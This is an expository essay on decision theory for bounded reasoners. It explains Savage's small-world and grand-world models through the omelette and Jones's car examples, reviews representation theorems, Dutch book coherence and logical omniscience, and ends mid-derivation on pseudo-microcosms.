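# Decision theory for bounded agents: reasoning with small-world models

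## Small worlds, the grand world and why reasoners need the first

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results depend on facts the chooser does not know. In its standard, Bayesian form, the chooser has probabilities, which measure how likely each possibility seems, and utilities, which measure how much each result is worth to the chooser. The best option has the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its results, weighted by their probabilities. Much later work starts from the version in Leonard J. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published 1954).

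Savage's theory describes a person with a complete and perfectly consistent view of everything that could matter, which nobody has. Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that he wanted economists to study instead the rational behaviour open to creatures with the information and computing power they actually have. Such creatures reason with small models, which include a few possibilities and options and leave out the rest. Savage himself raised the problem of whether decision theory has any authority over choices made in this way, but he did not settle it.

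### Savage's omelette

In Savage's main example, a man comes into the kitchen, where his wife has just broken five good eggs into a bowl, and offers to finish the omelette. A sixth egg lies unbroken beside the bowl and will go to waste unless he uses it now. He can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away.

The example contains the three elements of any decision in Savage's scheme. A state is a way the world might be. Here there are two states, one in which the sixth egg is good and one in which it is rotten. A consequence is what happens to the person, such as getting a six-egg omelette and having a saucer to wash. An act is an option that yields a consequence in each state. Savage identifies the act with that pattern of consequences, so two options with the same consequences in every state count as one act.

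Savage gave no numbers. Suppose that the man thinks the egg 90% likely to be good, and that the consequences have the utilities below.

| Act | Egg good (0.9) | Egg rotten (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette: 10 | no omelette, five good eggs lost: 0 | 9.0 |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 9 | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 7 | 8.8 |
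| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg lost: 7 | five-egg omelette: 8 | 7.1 |

Breaking the egg into the bowl scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0. Breaking it into the saucer scores 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, and throwing it away scores 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 7.1. So he should break it straight into the bowl, which beats the saucer by only 0.2.

Little separates the first two acts. If p is the probability that the egg is good, the bowl is worth 10p, the saucer 7 + 2p and throwing the egg away 8 − p. The bowl is best only when p is above 7/8. Between 1/3 and 7/8 the man should use the saucer, and below 1/3 he should discard the egg unopened. The choice depends just as much on the utilities. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, observe that a cook who does not much mind washing up may prefer the saucer. If a dirty saucer reduced utility by half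 a unit instead of one, then at p = 0.9 the saucer would be worth 9.3 and the bowl 9.

Savage anticipated two objections to the table. The first is that the man may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette, in which case the entry "no omelette" is a guess. Savage's answer is to divide each of the two states according to whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette, which gives four states. The second objection is that a ruined omelette is not the final outcome, because someone still has to provide breakfast. Savage's answer is to split the acts, so that "break into bowl" becomes "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" or "break into bowl, and in case of disaster take the family to a restaurant".

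Both repairs work but make the table bigger. Each further yes-or-no doubt doubles the number of columns, and there is no obvious place to stop adding doubts.

### Two sizes of world

In Savage's vocabulary, a small world is a restricted set of states, acts and consequences that a person uses for one or a few decisions. The omelette table is an example. The grand world is a description detailed enough to settle everything the person cares about in all their decisions.

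A single state of a small world corresponds to many states of a larger one. Savage illustrates this with a dozen eggs, only one of them brown. If each egg may be good or rotten, the dozen has 2^12 = 4,096 possible states. Someone who cares only about the brown egg needs only two states, and one of them, "the brown egg is rotten", covers 2,048 of the 4,096. The small world partitions the larger one, dividing its possibilities into cells that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Savage distinguishes merging states in this way from dropping states that seem virtually impossible, which also shrinks a world. *Humility and Complexity* (Greco 2025) gives an example of dropping states, in which a poker player never considers that an opponent might hold a card from outside the standard 52.

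Savage thought that, in principle, a person does no harm by using the larger of two worlds, and the largest of his examples is the entire past, present and future of the universe. He was reluctant to use one enormous world for every decision, partly because nobody can say precisely what such a description would contain, and partly because small worlds fitted to the occasion make the work simpler. But his theory still relies on the enormous world. Taken strictly, he wrote, a person has only one decision to make in a lifetime, which is how to live, and everyday choices are parts of it.

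Savage expressed the tension with two proverbs. Following "Look before you leap" means foreseeing what might happen and deciding now what to do in each case, while following "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" means leaving later problems for later. His formal theory takes the first approach. It treats what looks like a series of decisions as a single choice of a policy, which must specify an action for every situation that might come up.

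If someone will learn the answers to five yes-or-no questions and then choose between two actions, the answers can come out in 32 ways. A policy assigns one of the two actions to each, so there are 2^32 policies to compare, more than four billion. Planning a whole life would involve many more questions. Savage called the idea of planning one in full detail "utterly ridiculous" because the task is beyond human power, not because the planner might come to regret the plan. He added that planning a picnic or playing a game of chess on the same principle is also beyond human power.

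Savage kept the "look before you leap" principle anyway, because he took crossing bridges as they come to mean confining attention to a world small enough for the principle to apply. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reads such passages as confining the whole theory to small worlds. "I am unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds", Savage wrote, and he suspected that the selection was a matter of judgment and experience for which no complete and sharp principles exist. He took some comfort in people having plenty of practice at it and largely agreeing.

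### Why the grand world is out of reach

Savage's "utterly ridiculous" was an appeal to common sense. Later writers gave reasons that one can count.

If a person cares about n logically independent yes-or-no propositions, there are 2^n possible states. Ten propositions give 1,024 states, and thirty give more than a billion. In the course chapter *Bounded Rationality*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a robot with beliefs and values about just 50 propositions, which he calls an absurdly small number, and finds over a quadrillion states. The robot needs more than 50 stored probabilities, because the probability that two propositions are both true does not follow from the probability of each. If there is a 50% chance that the window is open and a 50% chance that there are people in the street, the chance of both could be anything from zero to 50%, depending on how the two are connected.

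Connections between propositions often follow a pattern that lets a modeller use fewer numbers. Schwarz's windows and pedestrians both depend on the weather. Once the robot knows whether it is warm, an open window may give it no further information about the street, and then five numbers are enough for the three propositions instead of seven. The reduction grows quickly with size. If a robot's surroundings can be in any of 100 conditions at each of ten moments, there are 10^20 possible histories, but if each condition depends only on the one before, fewer than a million numbers are enough to give the probability of every history. Bayesian networks, diagrams that record which quantities depend directly on which, exploit such patterns systematically. Schwarz reports that in practice this is generally still not enough, and that designers also ignore the distant future and settle for approximate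 answers.

Greco uses Savage's own example of chess to show that grand-world reasoning would be hard even without probability. Chess involves no chance, since the current position and the move determine the next position. To play by grand-world reasoning, a player would follow every possible game to its end, mark each final position as won, lost or drawn, and work backwards, choosing the best move at each turn for the player who has to move. In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved that either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force a draw. Two ideal players would therefore agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move. Real players still play the game because neither they nor their computers can search every possible line of play.

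But probabilities add a burden of their own, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman thought it decisive. In *Change in View* (1986), he treated explicit belief as all-or-nothing for the purposes of reasoning, because he thought extensive use of probabilities too complicated for finite minds. His argument starts from conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning. A person who learns evidence E should replace the old probability of a hypothesis H with the old probability of H and E together, divided by the old probability of E. The rule requires a probability for the combination of H and E. Ten pieces of evidence, each of which might turn out true or false, make 1,024 combinations, and the person needs a probability for H together with each of them, then another 1,024 probabilities for the next hypothesis.

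Staffel (2012), in *Can there be reasoning with degrees of belief?*, replies that nobody has to store all those numbers. People may use shortcuts that come close to the rule, and they can work out a combined probability when the evidence arrives. Suppose someone gives four horses, Aristotle, Bacon, Confucius and Descartes, chances of winning of 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15, and then hears that Aristotle will certainly not win. They can then divide each remaining chance by 0.6 to get 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, without having worked out these numbers in advance.

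This is a good reply to the claim that people cannot reason with degrees of belief at all, but it does less to show that they can reason about the grand world. The calculation is easy because someone has already reduced the afternoon's possibilities to four horses and one winner, and Staffel accepts that people lack the capacity to reason with degrees of belief in the ideal way. Greco adds that Harman's alternative doesn't avoid the problem, since reasoning with a large enough stock of yes-or-no beliefs is also intractable.

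In 1990 the computer scientist George Cooper proved that exact Bayesian inference, the calculation of exact probabilities given the evidence, is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If they are right, no procedure can quickly compute exact probabilities for every model, though many particular models may still be easy.

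### What approximation rescues

As Greco relates, Cooper urged researchers to stop looking for one efficient method for all cases and to work on special cases, average cases and approximations. Approximate inference has since become a large field, and Greco concludes from it that reasoning with probabilities need not be intractable if answers close to the true ones are good enough. Cooper's theorem concerns exact answers and does not itself show that approximate answers are easy to compute.

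Approximate answers are enough for many decisions. The omelette-maker who puts the chance of a good egg anywhere between 0.88 and 0.92 will choose the same act as one who knows it is exactly 0.9. Some rules don't require calculating expected utility at all. Schwarz borrows the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's example of a fielder, who can catch a ball by moving so that the angle to it stays within a certain range, without computing where it will land. The principle of maximising expected utility concerns which act to choose, so an agent who reaches the right act by habit or rule of thumb has not violated it.

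None of these methods determines which small world to use. An approximation method starts from a model whose variables and connections somebody has already specified, and approximates the numbers that the model implies. If a guest is allergic to eggs and the table has no column for allergies, a better estimate of the chance that the egg is rotten will not help. Rules of thumb have a similar limitation, since a person must still judge when a rule applies. Greco accordingly divides decision-making into two stages, in which an agent first settles on a manageable problem and then solves it. Approximation makes the second stage feasible, but Greco's account leaves the first largely unexplained. He connects the first stage with the frame problem, the puzzle in artificial intelligence of how an agent attends to what is relevant without examining everything.

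The standard theory also doesn't account for the time and effort that the first stage, or any thinking, takes. Savage's ideal person already knows every logical consequence of what they know. In a 1967 article quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage noted that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether one could amend the theory to allow for the cost of thinking, and was inclined to believe, though he couldn't show it, that the attempt would end in paradox. Reasoning about which model to use and how long to think is now called metareasoning. It is itself a decision that an agent has to make with limited means.

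### Laskey's two questions

Kathryn Laskey (1992), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, put these difficulties in the form that is easiest to work on. She was interested in building autonomous agents, and she started from a division of labour that other researchers had proposed. A metareasoner uses rules of thumb to construct a small-world model, and may later modify or replace it. Decision theory keeps the beliefs and recommendations within each model consistent with one another. This division fairly describes what human decision analysts do with their clients, but Laskey objected that it takes two things for granted.

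One question is what justifies using decision theory inside a small model, since the formal arguments for maximising expected utility assume that an agent's probabilities and preferences are coherent, or consistent with one another, in the grand world. The other is what theory guides the metareasoner's choice of small world. If the metareasoner chooses the model by rules of thumb, and the model determines the recommendation, then the recommendation depends heavily on those rules.

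Laskey proposed treating the agent's search through small models as an approximation to a larger model that the agent would prefer to use but cannot compute. She did not assume that the agent had real beliefs about the grand world, let alone that the larger model expressed them. This rules out the easiest answer to her first question, that a bounded agent has a complete and coherent view of everything but lacks the time to consult it.

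## Why coherence theorems assume a grand world

The usual answer to Laskey's first question, about what justifies maximising expected utility, is a representation theorem, which proves that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if they were maximising expected utility. If rationality requires the axioms, it also requires maximising expected utility. Savage's theorem is the best known, and its proof uses far more states and acts than anyone would list for an everyday decision such as what to cook.

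### Savage's theorem

Savage starts from a person's preferences among acts and assumes nothing about probabilities or utilities. He defines an event as a set of states, such as those in which at least one egg in the dozen is rotten. He lays down seven postulates, given here in plain words.

- P1. The person can rank any two acts, with ties allowed, and the ranking never runs in a circle.
- P2. If two acts have the same consequences outside some event, the preference between them does not depend on what those shared consequences are.
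- P3. Learning that an event has happened never changes the person's preference between two consequences, unless they had regarded the event as virtually impossible.
- P4. Which of two events the person would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize.
- P5. The person prefers at least one consequence to some other.
- P6. Suppose that the person prefers one act to another, and take any consequence, however good or bad. They can divide the states into finitely many cells so small that substituting this consequence in any single cell of either act leaves the preference as it was.
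- P7. If, given some event, the person likes an act at least as much as every consequence that a rival act could yield there, they like it at least as much as the rival.

P2 expresses Savage's sure-thing principle. If a businessman would buy a property knowing that the Republican candidate will win the next election, and would also buy it knowing that the Democrat will, then he should buy it without knowing who will win. P4 lets Savage infer judgements of probability from preferences. Someone who would rather win a dollar if the brown egg is good than if the white one is good considers the brown egg more likely to be good. P4 ensures that they would make the same choice if the prize were a penny.

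*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (Molnar 2017) states the theorem compactly. If a person's preferences satisfy all seven postulates, there is exactly one way to assign probabilities to events, and some way to assign utilities to consequences, such that the person prefers one act to another if and only if its expected utility is higher. The utilities are bounded above and below, and the preferences determine them except for the zero point and the unit, as with a temperature scale. The probabilities are finitely additive, which means that the probability that one of finitely many non-overlapping events occurs is the sum of their probabilities.

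### What two states leave open

The omelette problem has two states and therefore four events: the egg is good, it is rotten, it is either, and it is neither. If the man would rather stake a dollar on "good" than on "rotten", he gives "good" a probability above 1/2, but that probability could be 0.51, 0.9 or 0.99. His ranking of the three acts narrows the range only if we already know his utilities. Even with the utilities assumed earlier, ranking the bowl first shows only that the probability is above 7/8.

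Gaifman and Liu point out that a finite collection of events usually leaves the probabilities open in this way. The exceptions depend on exact ties. For example, someone who is indifferent between staking a prize on "good" and staking it on "rotten" must give each a probability of exactly 1/2.

In some finite cases, no numerical probabilities match an agent's ranking of events from less to more probable. Bruno de Finetti proposed rules for such rankings. The ranking must include all events, no event may rank below the impossible one, the certain event must rank above the impossible one, and adding the same event to both sides of a comparison must not change the result if it overlaps neither side. These rules follow from P1 to P5. De Finetti asked whether numerical probabilities can always match a ranking that obeys the rules when there are finitely many states, and Savage left the question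 open in his original text.

In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed that they cannot, with a counterexample that has only five states. Call the states A, B, C, D and E. The rules allow a person to make all four of these judgements:

- A is more probable than "B or D".
- "C or D" is more probable than "A or B".
- "B or E" is more probable than "A or D".
- "A, B or D" is more probable than "C or E".

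Across the four comparisons, each state appears as often on the more probable side as on the less probable side. Adding the comparisons up would therefore make a number greater than itself, so no probabilities can fit all four.

### Dividing the states without end

P6 removes both problems, and Savage defends it with an example about coin tosses. Suppose someone would rather stake a prize on event C than on event B. They consider the 2^n possible sequences of n coin tosses. If n is large enough, every sequence is so improbable that they would still rather bet on C than on "B or this particular sequence". If C has a probability of 0.60 and B of 0.59, seven tosses of a fair coin are enough, since each of the 128 sequences has a probability below 0.008. The coin doesn't have to be fair, as long as no single sequence is too likely.

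To measure an event's probability, Savage divides the states into n cells that are nearly equally probable, meaning that no group of r cells is more probable than any group of r + 1. He then finds the largest number of cells, k, that together are no more probable than the event. The event's probability must lie between (k − 1)/n and (k + 2)/n. If n is 1,000 and k is 899, it lies between 0.898 and 0.901. As n grows, the bounds converge to a single number.

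P6 can hold only in a model with infinitely many events. In the omelette problem, "rotten" is more probable than the impossible event, so P6 requires dividing the states into cells that are each less probable than "rotten". The only possible cells are "good", "rotten" and the two together, so every division has a cell at least as probable as "rotten". The same problem arises in every finite model, because one of its non-negligible states is the least probable, and the model cannot divide that state further.

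The postulate also rules out some preferences people might want to defend. Molnar imagines an economist who accepts the other six postulates but would not bet their life against a penny at any odds. If the economist prefers a penny to nothing, P6 implies that they should still prefer the penny when it comes with a small enough chance of death.

### The countable unions

Savage's proof also assumes that the union of an infinite sequence of events is itself an event. To obtain his nearly equal cells, he has to cut events in half. He cannot always do so exactly, so he splits an event into two roughly equal parts and a leftover, shares out some of the leftover between the parts, and repeats. The leftover shrinks by at least half each time but may never disappear. To get rid of it, he combines the infinitely many pieces added to one side into a single event.

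Savage therefore assumes that the union of any countable collection of events (one that can be listed first, second, third and so on) is itself an event. Mathematicians call a family of events a σ-algebra if it has this property and also contains the opposite of each event. Savage admits that the assumption "may seem peculiar", since he does not require probabilities to add up over infinite collections, but he sees no way to avoid it. Together with P6, it makes the world very large, with at least as many events as there are real numbers.

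Gaifman and Liu prove that the assumption is unnecessary. They split the states into two main parts and a leftover, rather than exact halves, then split each main part in the same way. After k rounds, this gives 2^k main parts and 2^k − 1 leftovers. Their central theorem is that, for any non-negligible event, one can redraw all these divisions, enlarging the main parts, until the leftovers together are no more probable than that event. Adding the combined leftovers to one of the main parts then produces 2^k nearly equal cells, and Savage's counting method works as before.

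The probabilities are still unique, and little is lost. In Savage's version, for any fraction, such as half, every event has a part with exactly that fraction of its probability, while Gaifman and Liu's version guarantees only parts that come as close to the fraction as one likes.

### Acts that nobody could perform

To derive utilities, Savage compares consequences by comparing constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state. He needs a constant act for every consequence, although he does not state this in any of his postulates. In his omelette example, this requires an act that produces a good six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten.

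Savage sometimes counts every way of assigning consequences to states as an act. The omelette table has six different consequences and two states, so there would be 6 × 6 = 36 acts, of which the man can perform only three. As Gaifman and Liu observe, he would have to take the miraculous omelette seriously enough to rank it alongside his real options, not just imagine it.

Describing the consequences more carefully makes the difficulty worse, as another of Savage's examples shows. Before a picnic, a person can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. If the consequences are owning one or the other, the preference between them depends on whether the picnic is near water, and P3 fails. Savage therefore treats the purchases as acts and describes the consequences as experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends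 swim.

This makes P3 plausible. But Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that a constant act must then give the person a refreshing swim even in the state where they are sitting on the beach with a racket. Adding detail to a consequence reduces the number of states in which it could happen.

Gaifman and Liu reject replacing each consequence with a sum of money that the man values equally, even though someone could pay him that sum whether the egg is good or rotten. They object partly because it isn't clear what it means for a sum to be equivalent to an omelette when his task is to finish making the omelette. They also think the replacement would give up the main attraction of Savage's theory, its ability to evaluate consequences that have nothing to do with winning or losing money or goods.

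Their own solution needs only two constant acts, provided that the person prefers one to the other. For example, these could be receiving ten dollars in every state, with a utility of 1, and receiving nothing in every state, with a utility of 0. Suppose the probability of a good egg is 0.9. To find the utility of the six-egg omelette, we compare two acts. The first yields the omelette if the egg is good and nothing otherwise. The second yields ten dollars if some other event happens and nothing otherwise, with the event chosen so that the man is indifferent between the two acts. If that event has a probability of 0.45, the utility of the omelette is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. This method doesn't require anyone to say what a six-egg omelette would be worth in the state where the egg is rotten.

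This method covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences. Gaifman and Liu think this is all a theory of decision needs, since people choose among finitely many options with finitely many consequences in total. Savage had considered a similar argument. If one rounds the length of a human life to the nearest microsecond and ignores lives longer than a thousand years, only finitely many lengths remain. He resisted it because it would also make infinite sets irrelevant to all applied mathematics, where they greatly simplify the work.

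Gaifman and Liu reply that Savage's system is meant as a philosophical foundation for personal probability, so mathematical convenience should not decide the matter. Their position is the stronger one for small worlds, because an agent that can consider only a few consequences loses nothing when a theorem does not cover acts with infinitely many.

### Building an infinite world from finite ones

Without the countable unions, the infinite world can be much smaller. Gaifman and Liu describe how to build one from a finite model by repeatedly splitting its states. Each split takes into account some features of reality that the original states leave out.

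In the omelette problem, the two states do not specify how a coin would land. Adding one toss gives four states, and adding a second gives eight. The event "the egg is good" becomes the set of finer states in which the egg is good, and every comparison the man made in the two-state model stays the same.

At each stage, the builder takes one requirement of P6 that the model does not yet meet and splits the states finely enough to meet it. The new states add new requirements, but the builder can order the work so that every requirement is eventually met. No single stage satisfies P6 completely, but the limit of the sequence does, and it has only countably many states and events. The construction must start from comparisons that fit some numerical probability, so it cannot start from the five-state counterexample.

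Savage's largest example of a world, the complete history of the universe, is therefore far more than the theorem needs. A carton of eggs and an endlessly tossed coin are enough to give every event a unique probability. But the extra precision comes from preferences that the builder adds, and the original model does not determine them. If the man has settled only that "good" is more probable than "rotten", one enlarged model can give "good" a probability of 0.6 and another can give it 0.9. Each probability is unique within its model, and both models agree with his original judgement, so the theorem does not show which precise probability a bounded agent's rough judgement represents.

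Gaifman and Liu's agent is still highly idealised. It has a complete ranking of infinitely many acts and unlimited powers of deduction and computation. When they call their theory "more realistic", they mean only that the agent has to evaluate fewer impossibilities.

### Logical omniscience

Savage's theory requires unlimited deduction even when the world is small. For example, a ticket might pay a dollar if 2^67 − 1 is composite (the product of two smaller whole numbers). It is composite, as Frank Cole showed in 1903 by presenting the factors. Arithmetic is the same in every state, so the ticket pays a dollar in every state. Savage identifies an act with the consequences it has in each state, so buying the ticket and accepting a certain dollar are the same act, and his ideal person cannot prefer one to the other. But someone who has not done the arithmetic might sensibly pay only 70 cents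 for the ticket.

The axioms of probability have the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives a version for sentences in which every logical truth has a probability of 1, however hard it is to recognise. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Savage accepted that the person in his theory could not be uncertain about any mathematical proposition that can be proved or disproved. He also doubted that George Pólya's programme for assigning probabilities to mathematical conjectures could lead to a truly formal theory.

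In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed what he called a slightly more realistic theory of personal probability, which tied the axioms to what a person knows. A logical truth must have a probability of 1 if the person knows it is true. If the person knows that two propositions exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their probabilities. On this view, someone who has never seen Cole's factors can value the ticket at 70 cents without being irrational, but should value it at a dollar after checking the multiplication.

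Hacking's proposal suits limited agents better, but it sets a low standard. Under it, a person who knows two facts and never puts them together has broken no rule, even if the consequence they miss is obvious. It would be reasonable to expect people to draw easy inferences and to excuse them from hard ones. Deciding which inferences to expect means weighing the value of each against the effort it takes. That is a problem of metareasoning, and axioms about what someone already knows do not solve it.

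### Coherence on a finite set of bets

De Finetti had another way of arguing for probabilities, which starts from betting prices. It works perfectly well in a small world.

Suppose the omelette-maker thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the egg is good, and 50 cents is a fair price for one that pays a dollar if it is rotten. He is willing to buy or sell either ticket at these prices, and a bookmaker sells him both.

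| | Egg good | Egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Price of both tickets | −$1.10 | −$1.10 |
| Payment from the "good" ticket | $1.00 | $0 |
| Payment from the "rotten" ticket | $0 | $1.00 |
| Result | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

A set of bets that together guarantee a loss is a Dutch book. If the man had priced the tickets at 60 and 30 cents, the bookmaker would have bought both from him for 90 cents and collected a dollar. The man is safe from a guaranteed loss only if his prices add up to a dollar. The argument uses two states and two tickets, and adding more would not make it stronger.

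De Finetti generalised this to any finite set of bets. He called a person's prices coherent if no combination of purchases and sales at those prices guarantees a loss. He proved that prices are coherent exactly when at least one set of probabilities for the possible cases would produce them. The person does not have to price bets on any other events or rank impossible acts.

The person can also add events later. Suppose the man pays up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the egg is good, and up to 70 cents for one that pays a dollar if a guest comes to breakfast, but has not yet considered whether both will happen. His prices imply that the probability of both must be between 0.6 and 0.7. It cannot exceed 0.7, because both can happen only if the guest comes. It cannot be below 0.6, because the egg has a 0.1 probability of being rotten and the guest has a 0.3 probability of staying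 away, so the probability that at least one of these happens is at most 0.4.

If he nevertheless prices the combined ticket at 50 cents, a bookmaker can sell him the two single tickets for $1.60 and buy the combined ticket from him for 50 cents. He has then paid $1.10 overall. If both events happen, he collects $2 and owes $1. If only one happens, he collects $1, and if neither does, he collects nothing. He never gets back more than $1, so he always loses at least 10 cents.

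Any price from 60 to 70 cents is coherent. If he chooses 65, the probabilities must be 0.25 for a good egg without a guest, 0.05 for a rotten egg with a guest, and 0.05 for a rotten egg without one. De Finetti proved that coherent prices on a finite set of events always leave at least one coherent price for any further event. Sometimes they leave only one, as when the price of "good" fixes the price of "rotten", but generally they leave an interval. So an agent that starts with coherent prices can add events to its model one at a time without being forced into incoherence.

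Checking whether a list of probabilities for logically complex sentences is coherent is NP-hard, as is exact Bayesian inference. The assumptions about betting are also open to question. Frank Ramsey, who gave a decision-theoretic account of probability in 1926, thought the betting method was fundamentally sound but limited. According to Gaifman and Liu, he noted that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many, and that people may like or dislike gambling for its own sake.

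The problem of logical omniscience also arises here. A bookmaker who knows Cole's factors can buy the man's ticket on 2^67 − 1 for 70 cents and be certain of a profit. On Hacking's proposal, this shows only that the man lost to someone who knew more than he did, as he might lose a bet on a race that the bookmaker had already watched. It doesn't show that he agreed to bets that he himself could see would lose money.

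### Which results need a rich world

Dutch book arguments concern probabilities and do not determine how to choose among acts such as using the bowl or the saucer. Another finite result partly addresses that choice if the utilities are already known. The statistician Abraham Wald studied acts that no alternative beats in every state, and Savage later wrote that careful study of such questions leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities.

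Suppose that a fourth way of handling the egg had a utility of 9.4 if the egg is good and 3 if it is rotten. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the bowl (10 and 0) and the saucer (9 and 7) has an expected utility of 9.5 if the egg is good and 3.5 if it is rotten. The coin toss is better in both states, so the fourth act is not the best choice whatever the probability of a good egg. In a finite problem, an act has the highest expected utility for some set of probabilities exactly when no other act, or random choice among other acts, beats it in every state. This gives a reason to choose as if one had probabilities, but it does not determine which ones.

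Ramsey's own method obtains exact probabilities without dividing the states endlessly, but it needs a rich supply of outcomes in place of Savage's rich supply of events. Ramsey begins with a proposition that the person considers exactly as likely as not and does not care about for its own sake, and uses it to measure the values of outcomes. If the person is indifferent between an outcome worth 9 for certain and a gamble that yields an outcome worth 10 if the egg is good and one worth 0 if it is rotten, their degree of belief that the egg is good is (9 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.9. This works only if there is an outcome worth exactly 9, and Ramsey's axioms guarantee one by making values correspond to the real numbers.

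| Result | Events or states required | Acts or values required | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem | At least as many events as real numbers, including all countable unions | A constant act for every consequence | Unique probabilities, and expected utility for all acts |
| Gaifman and Liu's version | Infinitely many events, which can be countable | Two constant acts, one better than the other | Unique probabilities, and expected utility for acts with finitely many consequences |
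| Ramsey's method | A proposition considered exactly as likely as not | A continuous scale of values | Exact degrees of belief |
| De Finetti's theorem | Any finite set of events | Bets on those events | Some probabilities that fit the prices, and usually an interval for each new event |
| Wald's result | Finitely many states | Known utilities and random choices among acts | Some probabilities that make an unbeaten act the best one |

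Only some coherence results need a grand world. An agent needs a rich world to derive unique probabilities and utilities from preferences alone, but not to avoid a guaranteed loss or to have some probabilities that fit its judgements.

A theorem can require infinitely many events without requiring a description of everything that matters. Savage's theory needs such a description because of P3, which is plausible only if each consequence includes whatever would affect how much the person likes it. The picnic example shows how easily a short description can omit something relevant. De Finetti's theorem avoids this difficulty only because it does not address whether the model includes the right things.

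## Coarser models: Savage's test and Jeffrey's averaging rule

Most consequences in an everyday decision table leave something uncertain. For example, "owning a tennis racket" does not settle whether the owner will get to play. In section 5.5 of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage asked when a person can rely on a small world with such uncertain consequences. He found a condition but no practical way to check it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey later proposed a rule for calculating expected utility that does not need this condition, because it gives the same answer however coarsely one divides the possibilities.

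### Prizes that are really gambles

*サヴェジ基礎論における術語Worldについて(9)* (園, 2000) reprints Savage's section with a commentary in Japanese. In Savage's example, Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible, each for a thousand dollars, or keep his money. The value of each choice depends on what happens later, although all three results seem certain. The convertible is more fragile, and it makes up for this only if Jones gets the long vacation he hopes for in a warm and scenic part of the country. If he or someone in his family falls ill, he will need the money more than a car. If prices are about to rise sharply, he should be glad to have spent the money on almost anything durable.

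Savage then supposes that Jones can choose among tickets in several lotteries. Each ticket wins the sedan, the convertible, a thousand dollars or nothing. In this small world, a state specifies which prize each ticket wins, an act is accepting a ticket, and the prizes are the consequences. In the grand world, however, each prize is itself an act, even "nothing". For example, what Jones gets out of owning the convertible depends on his health, his vacation and the price of everything else.

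In Savage's construction, a small-world state is a set of grand-world states, and a small-world consequence is a grand-world act with uncertain results. To work out what a ticket brings Jones in a particular grand-world state, we find the small-world state that contains it, look up the prize the ticket wins there, and determine what that prize is worth to him in the grand-world state. Jones prefers one ticket to another in the small world exactly when he prefers the grand-world act corresponding to the first ticket to the one corresponding to the second.

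Savage conceded that a prize is often a chance to choose among several acts. A thousand dollars, for example, can buy many things. He thought this description more nearly correct, but he simplified it by letting the best available act stand for them all. This assumes that Jones will identify the best use of the money when the time comes.

A small world is a microcosm if it satisfies all seven of Savage's postulates, each event has the same probability in it as in the grand world, and the utility of each prize equals the grand-world expected utility of having it. Savage called a small world that satisfies the postulates a "pseudo-microcosm", whether or not its probabilities and utilities agree with those of the grand world.

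### What the postulates catch

If Jones's preferences obey the postulates in the grand world, some of the postulates automatically hold in the small world. He can still rank the tickets without going in a circle (P1), and prizes that two tickets share still make no difference to his choice between them (P2). P7 also holds if there are finitely many prizes.

The remaining four postulates can fail. For example, P3 fails if Jones prefers the convertible in a state where he takes his vacation and the sedan in a state where he doesn't. P6 fails in any small world with finitely many states.

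Savage was encouraged to find that people can usually repair such failures by enlarging the small world a little, describing the prizes more fully and adding a series of coin tosses. The result is a pseudo-microcosm, which may still have the wrong probabilities.

### Right choices from wrong probabilities

Suppose the only prize is the sedan, and Jones thinks an economic boom and a slump are equally likely. In a boom, the sedan is worth 3 units of utility more to him than no prize. In a slump, when he can barely afford to drive it, it is worth only 1 unit more. He also has a fair coin, and how it lands doesn't affect the sedan's worth.

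A ticket that wins the sedan in a boom is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to Jones, and a ticket that wins it in a slump is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so he prefers the boom ticket. An observer who uses Savage's method will conclude that Jones considers a boom more probable than a slump, although he considers them equally probable.

To get a probability for a boom, the observer looks for a bet on the coin that Jones likes as much as the boom ticket. The sedan is worth 2 on average, so a ticket that wins it if two tosses produce at least one head is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Jones is indifferent between that ticket and the boom ticket, so the observer assigns a boom a probability of 0.75, although Jones's own probability is 0.5.

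The same thing happens in general. Let d(s) be the amount by which the prize is worth more than no prize in grand-world state s, and let E[d] be the average of d(s), weighted by the probabilities of the states. Let E[d;B] be the part of that average that comes from the states in event B. A ticket that wins the prize if B happens is worth E[d;B] more than no ticket, so Jones would rather bet on B than on C exactly when E[d;B] is larger than E[d;C]. Dividing by E[d] puts these amounts on a scale from 0 to 1:

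Q(B) = E[d;B] / E[d]

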